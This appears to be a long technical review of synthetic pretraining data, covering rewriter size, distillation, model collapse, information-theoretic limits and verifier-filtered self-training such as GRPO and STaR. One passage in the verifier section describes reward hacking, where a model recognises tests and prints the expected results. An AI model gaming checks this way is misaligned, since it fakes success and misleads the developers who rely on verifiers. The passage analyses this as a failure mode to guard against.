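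The two formulas differ in the same way. Because η cannot exceed 1, the law of Qin and colleagues cannot predict that replacing a human token with a rewrite will improve a model. For the 22-billion-parameter run, it treats the mixture with 32% rewrites as equivalent to about 60 billion fresh tokens, well below the 76 billion in the run without rewrites. It would therefore predict a higher loss for the mixture, but the measured loss was lower. The law of Roberts and colleagues allows an improvement, but assumes that it does not shrink as models and corpora grow. If the benefit comes from filling gaps, that assumption should eventually fail for a developer whose corpus has few gaps.

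The two laws agree better when human text is scarce. For a 3-billion-parameter model with 5 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter, the formula of Qin and colleagues allows paraphrases to add nearly four times the corpus, so it too predicts a substantial gain. Its limit for repetition is even higher, at almost six times the corpus, whereas Roberts and colleagues found that repetition alone made their models worse after three passes. Differences in training methods could explain this discrepancy, since Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay and tried values up to 16 times the usual one. Their formula also cannot represent text that makes a model worse, because η is never negative.

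Differences in how the teams counted compute do not explain their disagreement. Counting the compute used to generate rewrites makes rewriting look less attractive, yet the team that counted it reached the more favourable conclusion.

The gains from rewriting a fixed corpus matter more to the question of a text shortage than the gains from filling gaps in FineWeb-Edu. A leading developer can fill gaps by collecting a better mixture of human text, but once it has used all the good text it can find, it must choose between repeating that text and rewriting it. The evidence that rewriting helps then comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and mostly from runs with far fewer than 20 human tokens per parameter. Leading models with disclosed figures have about 20 to 40 tokens per total parameter, and the forecast for paraphrasing is much worse at that ratio.

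A single set of runs could test that forecast. A developer would train 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens of good, varied human text plus 420 billion tokens of either repeats or rewrites. Using the constants from Qin and colleagues, the repeats should lower the loss by about 0.07 and the rewrites by only 0.003. The rewriter should be a model of the same size, trained only on the same human text and a few examples of rewriting. The developer would need to tune weight decay separately for each run, and should test the models on both unseen documents from the same corpus and text from elsewhere. The run with rewrites would take about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP including generation, which is three and a half times as much as the largest run by Roberts and colleagues and less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

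## Whether a stronger model writes better training data

The rewriters in these experiments were mostly small models, but the loop requires each generation's model to write better training data than the one before it. When the task is rewriting existing text, larger generators stop helping somewhere between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, far below the size of leading models. When the task is solving problems, strength must matter at some point, because a model can't write out a solution that it can't find. But in the main comparison of teachers for reasoning models, the best teacher was not the model with the highest scores.

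### Larger rewriters

Kang and colleagues had versions of Llama 3 with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages in clear English and as questions and answers. They mixed the rewrites with ordinary web text in various proportions and trained about 200 models, each with 1 billion parameters, on 5 billion tokens. Rewrites from the 8-billion-parameter model consistently gave lower losses than those from the 3-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model's question-and-answer versions were about as useful as the 8-billion-parameter model's, and its clear-English versions were consistently worse.

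The runs were short and rewrites made up at most 20% of the text, both of which would tend to hide differences between generators. But neither can easily explain why the largest generator did consistently worse on one of the two styles.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) tested smaller rewriters in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of them rewrites, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks. Two passes over the human text alone gave 45.5%. Adding rewrites by Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Doubling the rewriter's size therefore added about 0.9 points up to 3 billion parameters and about 0.3 points after that. The team works for DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so it stands to gain from a finding that the recipe matters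 more than the size of the model.

A larger study from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had similar results. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions. They trained models of four sizes on 21 billion tokens, half rewrites and half good web text. The table gives each trained model's average score on 12 benchmarks, with the size of the Gemma model that wrote the problems across the top.

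| Trained model | 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Replacing the smallest rewriter with the 1-billion-parameter one raised every model's score by at least a point. Larger rewriters brought no steady gain beyond that, even though the two largest used 5 to 10 times as much computing time.

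The three teams found that gains level off at different rewriter sizes, perhaps because they gave the rewriters different work. Kang and colleagues started from unfiltered pages, which are harder to turn into good text. Niklaus and colleagues also tried a more demanding instruction, which asks the model to analyse the document and plan before rewriting. With that instruction, a 4-billion-parameter rewriter gave a score of 14.58, against 13.72 for a 1-billion-parameter one, so harder work seems to need a more capable rewriter. The exact threshold hardly matters for the loop of models training on earlier models' output, because leading developers built models larger than all of these sizes years ago.

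### Why a better model can be a worse rewriter

The simplest explanation for the levelling-off is that rewriting is easy. The source document supplies the facts, so the rewriter only has to understand them and put them in another form. Once a model can do that reliably, extra knowledge and reasoning ability add little.

General ability was also a poor guide when Maini, Dorna and colleagues compared rewriters from four developers using the same instruction:

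| Rewriter | Rewriter's own benchmark score | Score of the model trained on its rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.0% | 48.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |

The model with the lowest score produced the most useful rewrites. Four models are too few to establish that weaker models write better training data, but there is no sign in the table that stronger models do.

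Niklaus and colleagues found larger differences among rewriters from six model families, all with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters. Rewrites by SmolLM2 gave an average score of 16.55 over four instructions, and those by Qwen 3 gave 14.49. That gap of about two points is bigger than any consistent benefit from using a Gemma rewriter with more than 1 billion parameters.

SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably than Qwen 3. In a sample of 1,000 maths rewrites from each model, all of Qwen 3's contained both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But Qwen 3's rewrites were much more alike, and in a sample of 10,000 of them, more than three-quarters opened with the same word. The team argues that models learn less from such uniform text. Across their data, more rigid formatting correlated weakly with lower scores (−0.29). SmolLM2's developers had also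 trained it specifically on rewriting tasks, which may explain much of its lead.

Developers could therefore improve a rewriter by training it for variety or for the task. Yu and Xiong's SynPro, described earlier, does something similar, and its gains stopped after about three rounds. But the loop assumes that a successor that reasons better will automatically write better pretraining text, and these comparisons don't support that.

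### Teachers too strong for their students

Another explanation is that the trained models were too small to benefit from a strong generator. Kang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter rewriter was 70 times the size of the models trained on its output. Researchers have studied this kind of mismatch most carefully in distillation, where a smaller model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher).

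In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned to match their teachers' next-token probabilities on human documents, not on text the teachers had written, so the results apply to generated text only by analogy.

The team fitted this law to the students' final losses:

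L = T + T^(−h) × (1 + (T/(d × S))^(1/f))^(−k × f) × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c

T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens. The other letters are positive fitted constants.

Everything after the first plus sign is the amount by which the student's loss exceeds its teacher's. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more tokens. The other two factors grow as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. In an invented example, the student's loss might exceed its teacher's by 0.15 when the teacher's loss is 2.4, by 0.25 when it is 2.2, and by 0.55 when it is 2.0. The student's loss would then be 2.55, 2.45 and 2.55, respectively. The student does best with the middle teacher and worse with the strongest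 one. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

The teacher's size and training text affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The best teacher for a larger student has a lower loss than the best teacher for a smaller one.

This is the most encouraging result for the loop, because a developer training a new leading model would usually use a generator no larger than that model, so the generator is unlikely to be too strong. The flat results for rewriters come from training models with at most 6.2 billion parameters, and might not hold for much larger ones. There is weak evidence of this in the table from Niklaus and colleagues. The two smaller models did about 0.6 points worse with the 12-billion-parameter rewriter than with the 1-billion-parameter one, while the two larger models did 0.4 and 0.2 points better. But repeat runs with different random starting values varied by up to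 about half a point, so those two gains could be chance.

Under the distillation study's law, a student with unlimited parameters and tokens only matches its teacher. Some students in the experiments did better than their teachers, which the formula cannot represent because its term for the student's shortfall is always positive. Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain number of tokens, and that number rises with the student's size. A developer short of text might be below it. But the teachers had trained on a different part of the web collection from their students, so some of distillation's advantage may have come from the extra text.

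### Teachers for reasoning models

Writing a reasoning trace takes more ability than restating a page, because the model has to work out the answer. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested whether the model that solves problems best also produces the best training data. Their OpenThoughts project builds public datasets of worked answers. They used three reasoning models to answer the same kinds of question, then trained the same student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 answers from each.

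The table gives the results for programming questions. The last row shows what the student could already do before this training, calculated from its reported scores.

| Teacher | Code | Mathematics | Science | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 42.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.5 | 52.1 | 37.2 | 29.0 |
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 | 31.2 |

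QwQ-32B, from Alibaba, was the best teacher for all three types of question, although DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model on average. R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9% on a programming benchmark and by 8% and 23% on two science benchmarks. QwQ-32B may have been the better teacher because it belongs to the same family of models as the student, which could have made its style easier to learn, but the team did not test this.

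The form of a trace can matter a great deal. Training on answers from Phi-4-reasoning-plus cut the student's code score from 17.3 to 0.5. A teacher that was merely weak at programming would be unlikely to erase ability the student already had. More likely, the student picked up a habit that spoiled its answers, such as a format the tests could not parse.

Of these two strong teachers, the one with the higher benchmark score did not write better traces, but the experiment does not show that a teacher's strength is unimportant. Guha and colleagues trained their final model on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, and it averaged 55.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 24.0% for the student before training. A teacher no better than the original student would probably have achieved much less, though they did not try one. The experiment also did not isolate the questions that R1 could solve and QwQ-32B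 could not, which would matter most to the loop.

A stronger model did help with choosing questions. For mathematics, the team had a model answer each candidate question and kept the questions that drew the longest answers. Using GPT-4.1-mini for this gave an average score of 41.9, against 39.4 with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. Mathematical questions written by a model also worked about as well as those written by people, with scores of 58.8 and 58.5 respectively on the mathematics benchmarks. This partly eases the concern that people would have to keep supplying new problems, but it does not show that a model can keep writing harder ones.

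### Text that draws on the generator's own knowledge

A generator can also write new text about a subject, which requires knowledge that its source does not contain. A stronger model should have a clearer advantage at this, but the available experiments do not isolate that advantage.

Roberts and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zeyu Qin and others, a different team from the one behind the paraphrasing law in the previous section. Qin's team used a model with 123 billion parameters to generate mathematical text from educational web documents, then continued training models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on that text. The gains levelled off near 300 billion synthetic tokens, and larger models needed fewer tokens to get them.

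Because one model generated all the text, the study cannot show whether a better generator would have raised the limit. It does show that, at least in this subject, a developer can't make up for the lack of a better generator indefinitely by producing more text with the same one. Larger students needed fewer tokens, which could help the loop because each new model would require less synthetic text, but could also hurt it because a larger model would sooner stop gaining from a given generator's text. The earlier worked example needed 43 trillion extra tokens for a tenfold increase in compute, over 140 times the number at which gains levelled off in this study.

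Maini, Dorna and colleagues trained a model on synthetic textbooks and stories that Mixtral, a sparse model with eight 7-billion-parameter experts, had written from chosen topics. The trained model scored about 47%, almost the same as one trained on plain summaries of web pages by an 8-billion-parameter model. Drawing on the larger generator's knowledge therefore brought no clear benefit over summarizing what people had already written.

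In the other comparison, they had an 8-billion-parameter model continue partial web documents. Training on 10 billion tokens of human text plus these continuations gave 46.2%, the same as training on 20 billion tokens of human text. Repeating the 10 billion tokens gave 45.5%. The continuations seem to have been as good as new human text, but the team points out that the generator had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could pass on some of that knowledge. A developer whose best model has already been trained on all the good text has no such generator.

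### Where strength should matter

The case for a stronger generator is best when the data must include something missing from both the source text and the successor's other training text. The clearest example is a solution to an unsolved problem. A stronger model succeeds more often, so it can supply solutions that a weaker one would need too many attempts to find.

Some rewriting may also benefit from a stronger model. A mathematical paper often leaves out steps that its author considers obvious, and a model that could fill them in correctly would add something useful. The three studies of rewriter size all used ordinary web pages, which rarely need this, and none tested a leading reasoning model as the rewriter.

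Solved problems alone probably won't provide enough text, or enough variety, to pretrain a bigger model. Rewriting existing text can produce large amounts on any subject, but stronger generators have shown the least advantage at this task. A better reasoning model may therefore produce better reasoning traces for its successor without producing better pretraining text.

None of these studies trained a succession of generators and students, which would test the link directly. A developer could train a model on a fixed collection of human text and have it write a synthetic dataset, then train a second model on both and have it write its own version from the same sources. The developer would then train two more models, identical except that one used the first synthetic dataset and the other used the second. Comparing them would show how much the better generator helped. Repeating this over several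 generations would show whether the gain shrinks, and testing rewrites and solved problems separately would show where a stronger generator matters. The final models should be at least as large as the generators, and each comparison would need several runs, since the differences may be no bigger than the variation between repeat runs.

In Roberts and colleagues' experiment with a fixed corpus, new models outperformed the rewriters that had helped to train them, but did not then write training data of their own.

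## Whether training on model output degrades later models

Most experiments on rewriters and teachers stopped after one round. If each model trains on text from the one before and then writes text for the next, small losses could build up until the latest model is worse than the first. Researchers call this model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages. A model begins to lose rare content in early collapse, and by late collapse its output hardly resembles the original text and usually varies much less.

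Sceptics have good reasons to expect that training on model output makes later models worse. A model leaves out some of the rare things people write about and adds mistakes of its own. A later model trained on that text has no way to separate the mistakes from the rest, so it learns them too. Generating more text with the same model repeats the same mistakes. Since models now write about half of new web content, developers will collect such text whether they want it or not.

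### How resampling loses variety

The effect is easiest to see with numbers instead of text. A program could draw n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fit a new curve to them. It would then discard the numbers, draw n more from the fitted curve, and repeat.

The usual maximum-likelihood fit sets the variance, a measure of spread, to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the distances come out slightly too small. On average, each round multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/n, and after t rounds:

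expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

When n is 100, about 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds. A typical run keeps only about 13%, but a few runs with unusually high variance pull the average up.

Statisticians often correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any one run still shrinks towards zero with probability 1. This happens because random rises and falls multiply from round to round. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves the variance 1% lower.

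With large samples, the loss is very slow. If n is a million, the expected variance takes about a million rounds to fall to 37% of its original value. Training sets contain trillions of tokens, so this effect does not threaten common features of language over a realistic number of model generations.

Rare content is much easier to lose. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of M, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. A new sample of M documents will omit the fact with probability (1 − 1/M)^M, or about 37%. If each model trains only on the previous one's output, a lost fact can't come back, and the chance of losing it within ten rounds is about 84%. A fact that starts in 100 documents is almost certain to survive ten rounds.

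This calculation assumes a perfect model. Shumailov and colleagues point out that real models also introduce errors because a network may be unable to represent the true distribution and because training is imperfect. Larger samples don't remove either kind of error.

### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then prompted the resulting model with each block of 64 tokens in the collection and had it generate the next 64, which gave a synthetic dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process, and they published samples from as late as the ninth generation.

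Training on the real articles had cut the model's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 115 to 34. When the team kept none of the original text for later generations, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. The damage was minor when they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at every generation and trained for ten passes instead of five.

Given one prompt about medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled passage about church architecture, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

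The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but the method probably exaggerated it. The team generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search favours common phrasing, so it would remove some rare content even if the model had learned the original text perfectly. The team also retrained a small pretrained model on a narrow dataset, whereas a developer would pretrain a new leading model on a broad mixture.

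### Adding to the human text instead of replacing it

The worst results come from discarding the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared doing so with keeping the human text and every synthetic dataset made since.

They analysed a chain of linear regressions, a standard simplified model in which each regression learns from labels that earlier ones produced, with fresh random noise. If each new dataset replaces the last, the noise from every round adds fully to the error, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the data from round i are only 1/i of the training set when they first enter it. Their noise shifts the fitted model by 1/i as much, and because the error is squared, it adds only 1/i² as much to the error:

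error after t rounds = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × error of the first model

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, the developer discards all earlier data but makes each new synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been.

| Models trained so far | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep all the data |
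|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The proof assumes that a linear model can represent the truth exactly, that there are more examples than parameters, and that every round adds the same amount of data with independent noise. Because the noise is independent, the errors tend to cancel out. The proof does not cover a generator that makes the same mistake every time.

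Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained chains of language models from scratch, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the training data with each new model's output raised the loss at every model size, while adding that output to the existing data kept it steady or lowered it. Because accumulating data also made the training sets larger, the team tried purely synthetic sets that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than when the replaced data stayed the same size.

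Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

In the favourable proof, accumulating data limits the damage, but no later model does better than the first. The loop that optimists hope for requires each model to improve on the last.

Accumulation also requires an ever larger training set. *Collapse or Thrive* considers a developer who keeps all the data but can train on only a fixed amount each time. As the synthetic text accumulates, a random sample contains less and less human text, and the loss rises slowly. A developer can avoid this by fixing the share of human text instead of sampling at random. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes from a simple statistical model of language that training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, and that a developer who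 mixes in real data must still limit the synthetic part. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a similar result, in which training on a fixed human dataset plus synthetic data stays stable if the synthetic share is small.

Branwen argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that the collapse results do not apply to real training, because no developer discards all its human text and trains on random model output. This is a fair objection to the experiments that replace human text with model output, but some researchers have found problems even when the human text stays in the training data.

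### Whether a small synthetic share can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, warn that even 1% synthetic data can make larger training sets stop helping. They also used linear regression, but gave the synthetic data a systematic error. When there are many more examples than parameters, the error on real data is approximately:

error = σ² × d/n + f² × c²

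Here σ² is the variance of the random noise in the labels, d is the number of parameters, n is the total number of examples, and f is the synthetic share. c² measures how much the rule behind the synthetic labels differs from the true one. If f stays fixed as the dataset grows, the first term shrinks but the second doesn't change, so the error levels off at f² × c².

The 1% claim is correct within this model, but it does not mean that a 1% share does much harm. If σ² and c² are both 1, the error cannot fall below 0.0001 with a 1% share. The random part of the error shrinks to that level only when there are 10,000 examples per parameter. With a one-third share, the minimum is about 0.11, and the random part reaches it at nine examples per parameter.

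The result also assumes plentiful real data. A developer who is short of human text would instead add synthetic data to a fixed human dataset. Let h be the error from the human data alone. Adding synthetic data until it makes up a share f increases the total number of examples, so the formula becomes:

error = h × (1 − f) + c² × f²

The error is lowest when f = h/(2c²), if that is below 1. If c² and h are both 0.1, the best mixture is half synthetic and has an error of 0.075, a quarter lower than with human data alone. If ten times as much human data lowers h to 0.01, the best synthetic share is 5%, and it reduces the error by only 2.5%. So the equation behind the warning also implies that synthetic data can help when human data is scarce. The benefit shrinks as the human dataset grows, much as Qin and colleagues found for paraphrases.

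This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues because they assumed random errors, which average out, while Dohmatob and colleagues assumed a consistent error. Dohmatob and colleagues also defined synthetic data as anything from a different distribution than the test data. By that definition, web pages written by people count as synthetic if the test consists of encyclopedia articles. Their theory does not cover cases where rewriting a text makes it better for training.

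Their language experiment gives the warning some support. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on a collection of children's stories, had it write more from the same prompts, and mixed its stories with the originals. Even moderate amounts of the synthetic stories made the loss fall more slowly as training continued. The team predicted that the curves would eventually level off but did not observe this in the experiment.

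Their results for bigger models are more worrying. In their theory, poor synthetic data usually harms larger models more, unless those models have more parameters than training examples. The team trained models with 124 million, 166 million and 204 million parameters on synthetic stories. The larger models did better up to about 10 billion tokens, but the smaller ones did better beyond about 30 billion. A larger model may copy a small generator's faults more exactly. The test used no original stories, and the generator was no bigger than the models trained on its output, so the results are weak evidence about a large model trained on a careful mixture of original and synthetic text.

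In both teams' language experiments, other models had also written the stories used as "real" data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and Mixtral wrote the collection that Dohmatob and colleagues used. Simple stories for small children contain few rare facts for a model to lose, so neither experiment tests early collapse well.

### Using the model's own confidence

*ForTIFAI* (2025) is one of two proposed remedies that rely on how confident a model is in its predictions. It starts from the observation that models are more confident about text they generated than about text they have not seen. It proposes a training loss called truncated cross-entropy, which ignores a token if the model already gives the correct answer a probability above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a token predicted with 95% probability would have no effect, while one predicted with 20% probability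 would count in full. Training then does less to reinforce what the model already expects, which helps the model keep rare content.

The journal npj Artificial Intelligence has since published the method. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports that the method let models tolerate a share of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high before they showed the effects of collapse. The method delays collapse but does not rule it out, and it can't restore a fact that has already disappeared from the training text.

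*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a method in which a model uses its own confidence to filter its output before the next round of training. The paper shows that errors grow exponentially from round to round without enough real data, and that under the paper's assumptions this filter alone can prevent collapse. But the filter would have trouble catching mistakes the model is confident about.

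### The argument from information

A more general objection is that a model can't learn anything about the world from its own output. It rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies the theorem to models that train on their predecessors' text.

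Let X be the facts and patterns that the developer wants the model to learn. One model's parameters determine what it writes, apart from random choices, and the next model learns only from that text. If I(X; model) is the amount of information a model holds about X, then:

I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model)

At best, the next model knows as much as the current one. In practice, sampling and training errors usually mean that it knows less.

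A related argument explains why a model has no reason to change when it trains on its own unfiltered samples. Training adjusts the parameters to make each sampled text more probable. Let p be the probability the model gives to a text, and let ∇ mean the rate of change as the parameters move. Averaged over all the texts the model might write, the adjustment is:

sum of p × ∇(log p) = sum of ∇p = ∇(sum of p) = 0

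The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Each sample pushes the model in some direction, but the pushes cancel on average, so the model only drifts randomly.

Changes in word frequency from one model to the next do not cancel out if the developer samples at a low temperature, a setting that makes probable tokens even more likely. Suppose a model is choosing between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, it picks the first word 69% of the time. A successor that learns this frequency and samples at the same temperature will pick it 83% of the time, and the model after that will pick it 96% of the time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced the training data each round. Error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

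Li and colleagues also describe training a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, which the model had to infer. Each new version learned from the previous version's judgments. Although the answers stayed the same, each version accepted fewer of them than the last, until the model rejected nearly all of them.

The theorem itself is not in doubt, but it applies only when nothing else enters the loop. If the developer keeps the human text, the next model can learn from that as well as from the current model's output. No model extracts everything its training text contains, so a successor can improve by learning more from the same text. For selection, which brings in outside information, Li and colleagues add a term for what the selecting signal, S, reveals about X:

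I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model) + I(X; S given the current model)

The extra term only makes improvement possible, and a judge that changes along with the model may stop supplying anything new.

### What computation can add

The information argument also leaves out the computation needed to work out what known facts imply. In standard information theory, anything that follows from known facts contains no new information. The few lines of rules in Conway's Game of Life, for instance, determine every later state of a grid of cells. But patterns such as gliders, which travel across the grid, are not obvious from the rules. Someone who can't simulate every cell will predict the grid much better after learning to recognise these patterns.

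Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners with limited computing power. Imagine describing a dataset in two parts, a program that predicts the data and a list of whatever the program gets wrong:

total length = length of the program + length of the data encoded with its help

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. A description of the data has two parts, a program that runs within the compute limit and the remaining information needed to reproduce the data, which looks random to the learner. Epiplexity is the length of the program that makes the two parts shortest in total. A list of random passwords has almost no epiplexity because it has no pattern to learn, while the code for a complicated algorithm has a lot.

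Unlike ordinary information, epiplexity can increase through computation alone. This helps explain how AlphaZero's large network learned far more structure than the short rules of its games seem to contain. Researchers can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Finzi and colleagues found that their estimates tracked later performance across several sources of data, but they warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

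This fits Branwen's point that training can store the results of a long search. A successor of the same design would learn little from text that a model wrote without searching, because it could do the same computation itself. A wrong answer may take as much computation as a right one, so the developer still has to choose between them. No amount of computation can reveal a fact that the existing text does not imply, such as the result of an election held after the text was collected.

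### Evidence from realistic mixtures

The large study by Kang and colleagues, which found the best results with about 30% rewrites, also tested the theory of collapse. They saw no sign of degradation from rewrites over the range they studied. For each mixture, they estimated the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text. The estimate was highest for ordinary web text alone and lowest for a mixture with one-third clear-English rewrites.

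If even a small synthetic share always limited progress, the web text should have had the lowest estimate of E. But the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues assumes that the human training text matches the test text, whereas Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages and tested on more varied and often better text. They also extrapolated their estimates of E from small models.

Kang and colleagues think the higher losses from textbook-style text are largely consistent with research on model collapse. In small training runs, the best share of this text in the training data was often below 5%. The advantage of using one-third textbook-style text over using only web text also seemed to shrink as models grew.

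It is less clear whether this was collapse. The share of textbooks that gave the best results rose as models and training sets grew together, but the theory of strong collapse implies it should fall as human data becomes more plentiful. Another explanation is that the textbooks covered fewer kinds of writing than the test.

The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web pages. Some words and symbols that were common in the tests hardly appeared in certain training sets, and models predicted them badly. But vocabulary alone did not determine the results, since mixtures containing rewrites did better than the web pages, which had the widest vocabulary and were closest to the tests in word frequency.

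Kang and colleagues tested only one round of rewriting, using a generator that had learned mostly from text outside the experiment. They found that a developer can add rewrites once without causing collapse, but they did not test whether rare content would survive if each new model rewrote the same documents to train the next one. Keeping the original documents in the mixture should protect much of that content.

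## How checking answers turns a model's attempts into better data

A model trained on its own unfiltered output drifts without improving. Training on a model's attempts can produce a better successor if a verifier first filters them. DeepSeek has documented one full round of this process, mostly in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. There is also little evidence that the gains extend to subjects where no program can check the answer.

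### Sampling, checking and training

Some developers sample several attempts at a problem, check each one with a verifier, and fine-tune a model on the attempts that pass, a method called rejection sampling. Other developers use the verifier's results as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of producing at least one right answer, and it will produce about three on average. If a perfect verifier removes the wrong answers, every answer left in the dataset will be right.

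The algebra that showed why unfiltered samples teach a model nothing also shows why checking helps. Let p be the probability the model gives to an attempt, and let r be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. If only accepted attempts count, the average adjustment to the model is:

sum of p × r × ∇(log p) = ∇(sum of p × r) = ∇(success rate)

Training therefore pushes up the model's success rate.

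Rejection sampling ignores failed attempts, but reinforcement learning can use them too. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If only one of 16 attempts is right, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong attempt's is about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

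### What a mistaken verifier lets through

Let p now be the model's success rate on a problem and e the chance that a wrong attempt passes. If every right attempt passes, the share of accepted attempts that are right is:

share right = p / (p + (1 − p) × e)

When p and e are both 5%, about three right and three wrong attempts out of 64 pass, so only about half of the data the developer keeps is correct. The table shows the correct share for other values.

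| Model's success rate | 5% of wrong attempts pass | 1% pass | 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The hardest problems need the strictest verifier, and they are also the ones from which the model has most to learn.

A verifier's random mistakes matter less over several rounds of training. If each new model were right as often as its training data, a verifier that passed every correct attempt and a random 5% of wrong ones would raise the success rate from 5% to 51% in the first round, 95% in the second and 99.8% in the third.

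Consistent mistakes are much more harmful. Suppose the wrong attempts that pass all use the same trick, such as recognising the tests and printing the expected results, which researchers call reward hacking. After one round, the new model would solve the problem 51% of the time and use the trick 49% of the time. Further rounds would not change this, because the verifier accepts both every time. In practice the trick might take over, since it may be easier to learn than a real solution.

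### An early version

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the loop with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a prompt containing ten worked examples. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The team kept the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tuned GPT-J on it and used the fine-tuned model to write the next dataset. They trained from the original GPT-J in every round, rather than the latest version, to avoid overfitting.

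The final model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. It was 12.5 points ahead of a GPT-J trained to answer without reasoning. The team also tested addition with numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums at the start and 89.5% of all the sums after 16 rounds.

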